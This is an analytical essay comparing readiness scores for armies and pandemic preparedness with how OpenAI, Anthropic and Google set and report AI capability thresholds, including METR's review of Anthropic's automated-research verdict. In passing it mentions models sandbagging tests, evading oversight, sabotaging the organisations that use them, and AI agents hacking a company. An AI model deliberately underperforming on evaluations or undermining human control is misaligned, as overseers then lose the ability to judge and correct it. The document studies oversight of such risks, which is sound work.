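The Pentagon's *Report on Progress Toward Security and Stability in Afghanistan* of April 2014 listed air support and intelligence among four gaps that would remain after the NATO mission ended. Early in 2021, Sopko warned that the Afghan air force could not keep its aircraft flying for more than a few months without foreign contractors. So the weakness was known, but it appeared in separate reports, not in the tiers.

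A rating of how the soldiers performed without American support might still have missed the loss of morale. Soldiers who train without helicopters know that the helicopters will be back next week, so an exercise can't show how they would fight if they believed that their ally had left and their government wouldn't pay them.

### Health scores and COVID-19

In 2020, health ministries could compare how many rated countries handled the same threat, which armies can seldom do with their rated units. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months. Many already had a Joint External Evaluation score from visiting experts and a score on the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile from public information.

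Najmul Haider and colleagues tested both scores in a 2020 paper in Epidemiology & Infection. They first looked at how long countries took to find their first COVID-19 case, up to 20 February 2020, while first cases could still be traced to travel from China. The scores had little predictive value, whereas the estimated risk of an infected traveller arriving explained about two-thirds of the variation in detection time. This was a small test, because fewer than 30 countries outside China had reported a case by then.

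They also compared the scores with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlations were 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both are weak, and countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths, not fewer as expected.

Under-counting could produce that result even if the scores were valid. Suppose a well-prepared country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and identifies 90 per cent of them, while a badly prepared one has 200 and identifies 20 per cent. The first reports 90 and the second reports 40. The scores are meant to measure, among other things, how well a country finds cases, so a country that deserves its high score will tend to look worse on this test.

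Age is another problem, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations. Haider and colleagues found that the share of people aged 65 or over predicted deaths much better than either score.

Later studies tried to address both objections. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, allowing for under-reporting and age. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

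Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in BMJ Global Health in 2023. They found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) after adjusting for age. But the result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from WHO or The Economist instead. Many countries lack reliable death records, so each set of estimates depends on a model. Some of the team had helped to produce the index.

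The index's best-known failure is the United States, which ranked first in 2019 and went on to lose more than a million people to COVID-19. The country did have strong laboratories and hospitals, but the index gave much less information about whether politicians would act early or whether people would follow advice and accept vaccines. As with the Afghan battalions, the score measured capability and was a poor guide to how that capability would be used.

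All three studies tested scores that outsiders had given or helped to set, so they provide little evidence about the scores that governments report for themselves. A fairer test of either kind of score would compare it with how well the country did the job it describes, for example by comparing a country's laboratory score with how many weeks it took to offer testing outside the capital.

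## How AI developers report capability thresholds

AI developers define dangerous levels of capability in advance, then use tests and expert opinion to decide whether each new model has reached them. They do this because they hope outsiders will never be able to test their ratings against a real disaster, as COVID-19 allowed them to do with health scores. An attack would be the clearest proof that a developer was wrong to decide that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon.

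### The scales in force

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have each written their own scale.

| Developer | Levels | Dangers covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
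| Anthropic | Four separate thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI, automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical capability levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control | An "appropriate governance function" |

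OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole process of making a threat with the right equipment and no human help.

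OpenAI needs strong safeguards before it releases a High model, but it needs them for a Critical model even during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four capability thresholds and no longer sorts future models into numbered levels. One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.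 The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that could automate research.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical for its hacking ability might cross none of Anthropic's thresholds. It therefore makes little sense to compare the companies by how many thresholds their models have crossed.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. In April 2026, Google added lower, tracked levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The wording is loose. For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and two experts could easily disagree about when that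 happens.

Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, because a model may improve between full assessments. Suppose experts think a score of 70 on some test would mean real danger, and that models gain up to 15 points between assessments. An alert at 55 should give enough warning, since a model that scores 54 today should reach no more than 69 by its next assessment.

When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. If staff conclude that it is still far from that level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but a developer in a hurry could also move it just to stop the alerts.

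### Who approves the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. Senior leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

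Google doesn't identify its "appropriate governance function" in the framework, so an outsider can't tell whether it is a committee or a single executive.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of vagueness was common. It scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it.

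Few of the companies described anyone whose job was to challenge decisions internally. The median score on having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent and three other companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without giving details. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores are for documents, and a company may have better procedures than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that they looked for commitments without assessing their quality. But an impossibly high standard probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance.

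### From a threat to a verdict

OpenAI uses tests to inform its decisions about the threat of biological weapons. It first describes how somebody could cause the harm and divides the process into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the biological agent. Specialists then write tests for those stages, including questions about how to fix failed laboratory procedures.

The testers try to get the best performance that a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. They also choose the model's most capable settings and give it the best available supporting software.

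OpenAI compares a model's test results with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the results and can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can also ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside assessment.

The group considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, so the scores don't automatically determine its decision. It is a little like the army commander who starts with a calculated tier and then decides whether to report a different one. OpenAI says it will publish the evaluations and the reasoning behind its decisions to release major models, with redactions where necessary. Outside readers also need to see the indicative threshold beside each score to tell when the group has departed from the numbers.

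A developer may also conclude that it can't rule out a model having crossed a threshold. If it then treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold, this is called a *precautionary designation*.

### Why ruling out became harder

A test is usually easier than the harmful task it stands in for. Answering questions about a virus takes less skill than making the virus, so a model that can't answer them almost certainly can't give much help in making it. If the model can answer them, the developer still doesn't know whether a novice could make the virus with its help.

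Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes a certain test. At first the other 90 are weak and nearly all of them fail, which shows that those models are not dangerous. Later the 90 improve until 81 of them pass too. Now 91 models pass and 10 of them are dangerous, so a pass raises a developer's estimate of the chance that its model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 11 per cent.

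The developer could write a harder test, but tests become more expensive and dangerous as they get closer to the real harm. A trial in which novices do laboratory work takes much longer than a set of questions, and nobody can responsibly test the final stage, which is releasing a pathogen.

According to its policy's changelog, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024 and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If staff can't make that case, Anthropic does not clear the model, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

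Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

Low scores aren't fully reassuring either. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to make it perform better. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which developers call sandbagging.

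A model reaches one of Google's tracked levels when it understands its situation and avoids basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This definition is convenient when proof is hard to get, because Google doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. But two models at that level could pose very different risks.

### Claude Opus 4

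In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level-3 safeguards, known as ASL-3, which it had not used for any earlier model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed the level-3 safeguards. It did rule out that the model needed level-4 safeguards.

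The threshold concerned models that could substantially increase someone's ability to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. He said the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID.

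A model giving better advice than earlier models is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how much more likely a novice is to succeed. The precaution seems right given that uncertainty and the number of people who could die.

Anthropic released the model despite the designation and announced the safeguards the same day. It had added classifiers, AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and paid people who found ways around them. It had also tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had described its plans for such safeguards in October 2024, which gave it at least seven months to prepare.

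On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its level-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions, not from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, so people may reasonably wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

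Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and could return it to level-2 safeguards if the model turned out not to need level 3. Its public page of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, doesn't list a return to level 2. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the page doesn't list the original level-3 designation either.

Anthropic may have little reason to revisit a precautionary designation. Under its July 2026 policy, it promises to maintain or improve the level-3 protections, which it now treats as its standard defence against known chemical and biological weapons. Once a company has built the classifiers and uses them for newer models, it saves little by removing them from an old one. The designation can therefore remain in place for years without anyone finding out whether it was correct.

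### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated its previous models no higher than High.

A model can reach Critical for cyberattacks in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them, without human help. The flaws must cover every level of severity.
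- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

In its August statement, OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinions, but gave no test scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* correctly reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

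OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use in which the model could take actions. It also said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

It is debatable whether this satisfied OpenAI's own rule. Under the framework, the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it halted only some of the work. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and the framework has no explicit rule for a model that might be. But a developer that can keep building a model while the model's level is uncertain has a reason to test slowly. A clearer rule would apply the same restrictions from the day the developer first says it can't rule out the Critical level.

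On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations. The company said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human guidance. This capability matches the first of the two routes to Critical.

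The definition had not changed, so the new rating came from better evidence, a more capable model or both. OpenAI attributed it to better evidence. However, some Astra training had continued in August, so the model OpenAI rated in September may have differed slightly from the one it had tested a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI could still release Astra under the Critical rating, and it presented stronger safeguards as the condition for doing so. As with Opus 4, the threshold determined how the developer would release the model, not whether it would. People may reasonably expect a "critical" rating to have more drastic consequences.

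### OpenAI's change to two levels

OpenAI's original scale, from December 2023, ran from "low" to "critical", according to a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that studies and tests AI models. OpenAI had argued that tracking these levels would help it get ahead of growing risks.

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its capability levels to High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives as the reason that each remaining level leads to specific commitments. This is an advantage, because a level that leads to no commitments is mostly a label. The drawback is that a model just below High now has the same status as a much weaker one, though publishing the scores would restore the lost detail.

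The same revision removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would address the problem through product rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still track it.

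Five months later, Google did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls this level exploratory and says the research is at an early stage. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably differ in their judgement of what belongs on such a scale.

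OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But when it designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the 2025 update. The announcement included a section on the safeguards that a Critical model needs, so OpenAI may have thought it had done the important part. It would still have been better to publish the standard before deciding that a model had to meet it.

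By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. This is a sensible direction, because a model that can break into other computers is dangerous well before its public release.

### Anthropic's dropped promise

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that it would not have to write the next standard under pressure, with a more dangerous model ready for release.

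Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without keeping this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which would show that a model was getting close to a threshold, and that these were missing.

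Obsolete seems to be right about the substance. In the changelog of its July 2026 policy, under March 2025, Anthropic says it had decided not to maintain its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explains that capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels and that keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

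That is a reasonable argument about how to design a scale, and Anthropic made the change openly enough for a careful reader to find it. But in the summary of the March 2025 revision on its updates page, Anthropic mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced. A reader who relied on the summary would think Anthropic had only added commitments.

### The 2026 rewrite

The larger change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

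Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may well be correct, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to continue development, and its rivals could use it too. Much depends on whether one developer's pause would persuade other developers or governments to act, which nobody can know in advance.

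Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances. If one of its models has crossed its automated-research threshold, or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors will rarely hold while several companies are close together. After readers asked about the new text, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases, but any company is free to do so, and Anthropic has not committed to it.

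The rewrite also introduced a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing these goals would reflect poorly on it but that they are not hard commitments. Anthropic presented the new version in its announcement as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Both descriptions fit, since outsiders now get a risk report every three to six months but have fewer firm promises to compare it with.

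All three companies now take their competitors into account to some extent. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers whether other public models already have the same capability and weaker protections. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Each company might relax its requirements only slightly each time, and always with a good reason, but the changes could add up to much weaker standards at all of them.

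Anthropic updated the rewritten policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those updates revised the wording of a capability threshold. The changelog makes these revisions easy to follow, but it would be more useful if Anthropic also stated whether each new wording would change the verdict for any existing model.

### What a developer gains and loses

The Astra finding illustrates how crossing a threshold can disrupt development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had not started its largest planned training run. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements,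 according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Monitoring was also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it added about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI incurred these costs partly because of the threshold and partly because its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the hack, and OpenAI would have needed better security and monitoring afterwards whatever it had decided about Astra.

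Announcing that a model has crossed a capability threshold can also be good publicity. To explain its decision, OpenAI had to announce that an unreleased model had made "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", which it would also want customers to hear. This doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. A company that wanted only attention could have hinted at a frightening model without accepting a formal rating and the resulting delays.

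Whether the safeguards are ready probably matters more than either motive. When they are ready, a precautionary designation imposes little burden and may even speed up a model's release, because the developer can stop trying to prove that the model is harmless. Anthropic was in that position with Opus 4. When safeguards aren't ready, the same designation can stop work for weeks, as it did at OpenAI. Findings of "not crossed" therefore need the most scrutiny when the developer had no safeguards ready.

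The law also gives developers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will" in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking rules they write themselves. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

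## Checking AI developers' threshold reports

In 2026, the independent evaluator METR had inside access to check Anthropic's verdict on its threshold for automated research. METR examined the company's evidence repeatedly, and in November Anthropic changed its verdict.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Most thresholds concern what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. This threshold also covers how fast a company's models are improving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also lists a bot, quotes the relevant parts of Anthropic's policy.

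Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings the improvement that would have taken two years at the baseline rate.

Under the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only bought far more chips would not qualify. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough.

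The baseline is the difficult part because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI. Anthropic has to estimate that from earlier years, when it had fewer staff, fewer chips and weaker models. An army rating a battalion's equipment can simply count the working vehicles and divide by the number the battalion needs.

### From February to September

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

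METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because by May it had results from its own tests of the model and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence.

The reviewers had more information than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the material Anthropic gave them. It also notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

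Anthropic had meanwhile seen its models' scores start to climb faster. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that they rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. An analyst calculates this ratio by fitting one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The range is wide because the ratio depends on the date chosen. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by its human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

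In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

In September Anthropic published a different kind of measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, which are related to the model being rated. People would have to grade a sample of the same work to determine how far the ratings overstate Claude's role.

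Even a perfectly accurate index would not show whether Claude had crossed the threshold. Claude might lead the easiest quarter of the work, which people used to finish quickly, with little effect on the overall pace. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Any error in the ratings carries over into such a forecast.

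The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated there that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal staff surveys, and counts of the code that different teams produced. They also held about 15 interviews and met often with two researchers whom METR considered the company's most knowledgeable about measuring the acceleration.

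The main finding came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the report, as quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

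The card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's explanation, according to Infobae, is that it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. As with a count of top-tier battalions, part of the change came from what was counted. Including the unreleased models was better in this case because the threshold concerns progress inside the company.

METR's staff also gave their own judgement, which was less precise than the calculation. Most people on the project thought the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. They had not expected a large acceleration when they started, according to thezvi, so their expectations are less likely to have biased them towards finding one.

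Another question under the policy is why the pace has risen. METR was confident that the reason was not faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models). It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration.

That estimate affects how close Anthropic was to the threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra 0.9 divides into about 0.72 from AI and 0.18 from everything else. Without AI the pace would then have been 1.18 times the old one:

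speed-up from AI = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = about 1.6

So the speed-up is smaller when measured against what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which is one of the policy's two comparisons. This calculation is very rough because the 80 per cent is a guess. AI was also probably helping a little before October 2025, which would raise the answer.

The index could overstate progress because it covers tasks that a computer can grade, and a model may improve faster at those than at messy research problems with no clear answer. METR also thought that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But if AI takes over more of the research, the pace could rise well beyond what the past year's scores suggest.

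METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop this, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of significant ones in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of the August risk report after reading both the public version and a private one. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

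METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but it would also describe 1.1, and few readers would have guessed that the company's own figures came within 2 per cent of the cut-off. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by giving the number.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The review is therefore good evidence that the public report was misleading about the size of the acceleration, but much weaker evidence that the verdict was wrong.

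### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures than 1.9. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

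METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. Suppose a research project's time is split evenly between coding, which AI makes 12 times faster, and waiting for experiments, which AI can't speed up. The project then takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its original time, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the employees were right about their coding, the company could still fall short of doubling its pace.

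Staff could also be wrong about their own coding productivity. When Anthropic published an earlier survey in which staff reported being about four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. These are basic things to publish with a survey. Redwood suggested that if Anthropic didn't think the answers meant much, it should say so or leave them out.

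METR's survey had similar difficulties. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR (2026) suspects this is because they remembered its earlier findings of a gap between how much AI helps people and how much they think it does.

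Direct experiments no longer easily resolve this problem. METR had been measuring how long developers took with and without AI, but its newer data were missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the benefit was probably a lower bound. Experiments may therefore understate the benefit while surveys overstate it, and the gap may widen as developers come to rely on AI.

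Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may well write longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and he notes that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

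### What the redactions hide

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

Readers can therefore check the benchmark trend to some extent, but not the analysis of bottlenecks or the forecasts for future models. The analysis and forecasts matter a great deal because expecting a doubling is enough for Anthropic to meet the threshold. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that even people at both organisations who had seen the hidden evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

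Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

The second reason is serious because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would increase the danger METR was studying. But it would not justify withholding the same material from a government agency that could keep it secret. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company has crossed a threshold. It would have been better if someone with less at stake had decided what to redact, or at least confirmed that each redaction was necessary.

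Military secrecy causes a similar problem, but Congress can still read the classified readiness reports. There was no obvious equivalent to that access for METR's 100 pages. thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Not met on Monday, met on Tuesday

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on Monday 9 November, four days after METR's report. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

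Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and so had a prospectus on file with the American securities regulator. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and an amendment to 2 November. On Tuesday 10 November the company amended it again. Zinner compared the three versions:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
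| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic said it based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

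The two statements can both be true because Anthropic was rating one model in the card and the company's trajectory, including models it hasn't finished, in the prospectus. For example, a company whose pace is 1.9 times its baseline this year, and which expects 2.3 times next year, can truthfully say that no current model has doubled its pace and that it expects a doubling.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it planned to assess the risk from each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

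thezvi accepts that future models will meet the threshold but argues that Anthropic should have applied it to Mythos 5.2 as well. With an estimate of 1.88 and nearly a third of the refits at 2 or above, Anthropic could hardly rule out a doubling. He is right about the statistics. Whether they decide the matter depends on who has to prove what, and a company that treated Opus 4 as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out might have been expected to do the same here.

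He also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to keep it below 2, because the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. There is little evidence for this. Weakening the model would also have been a poor way to avoid the threshold, because the pace of research depends on the models that Anthropic's staff use, and they had a newer internal one.

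The estimates had moved much less than the verdict:

| Published in 2026 | Source | Estimated acceleration | Verdict on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 | Not met |
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | No sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | None |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | 1.97 | Plausibly met by 15 July, though most researchers leaned against |
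| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not met by this model |
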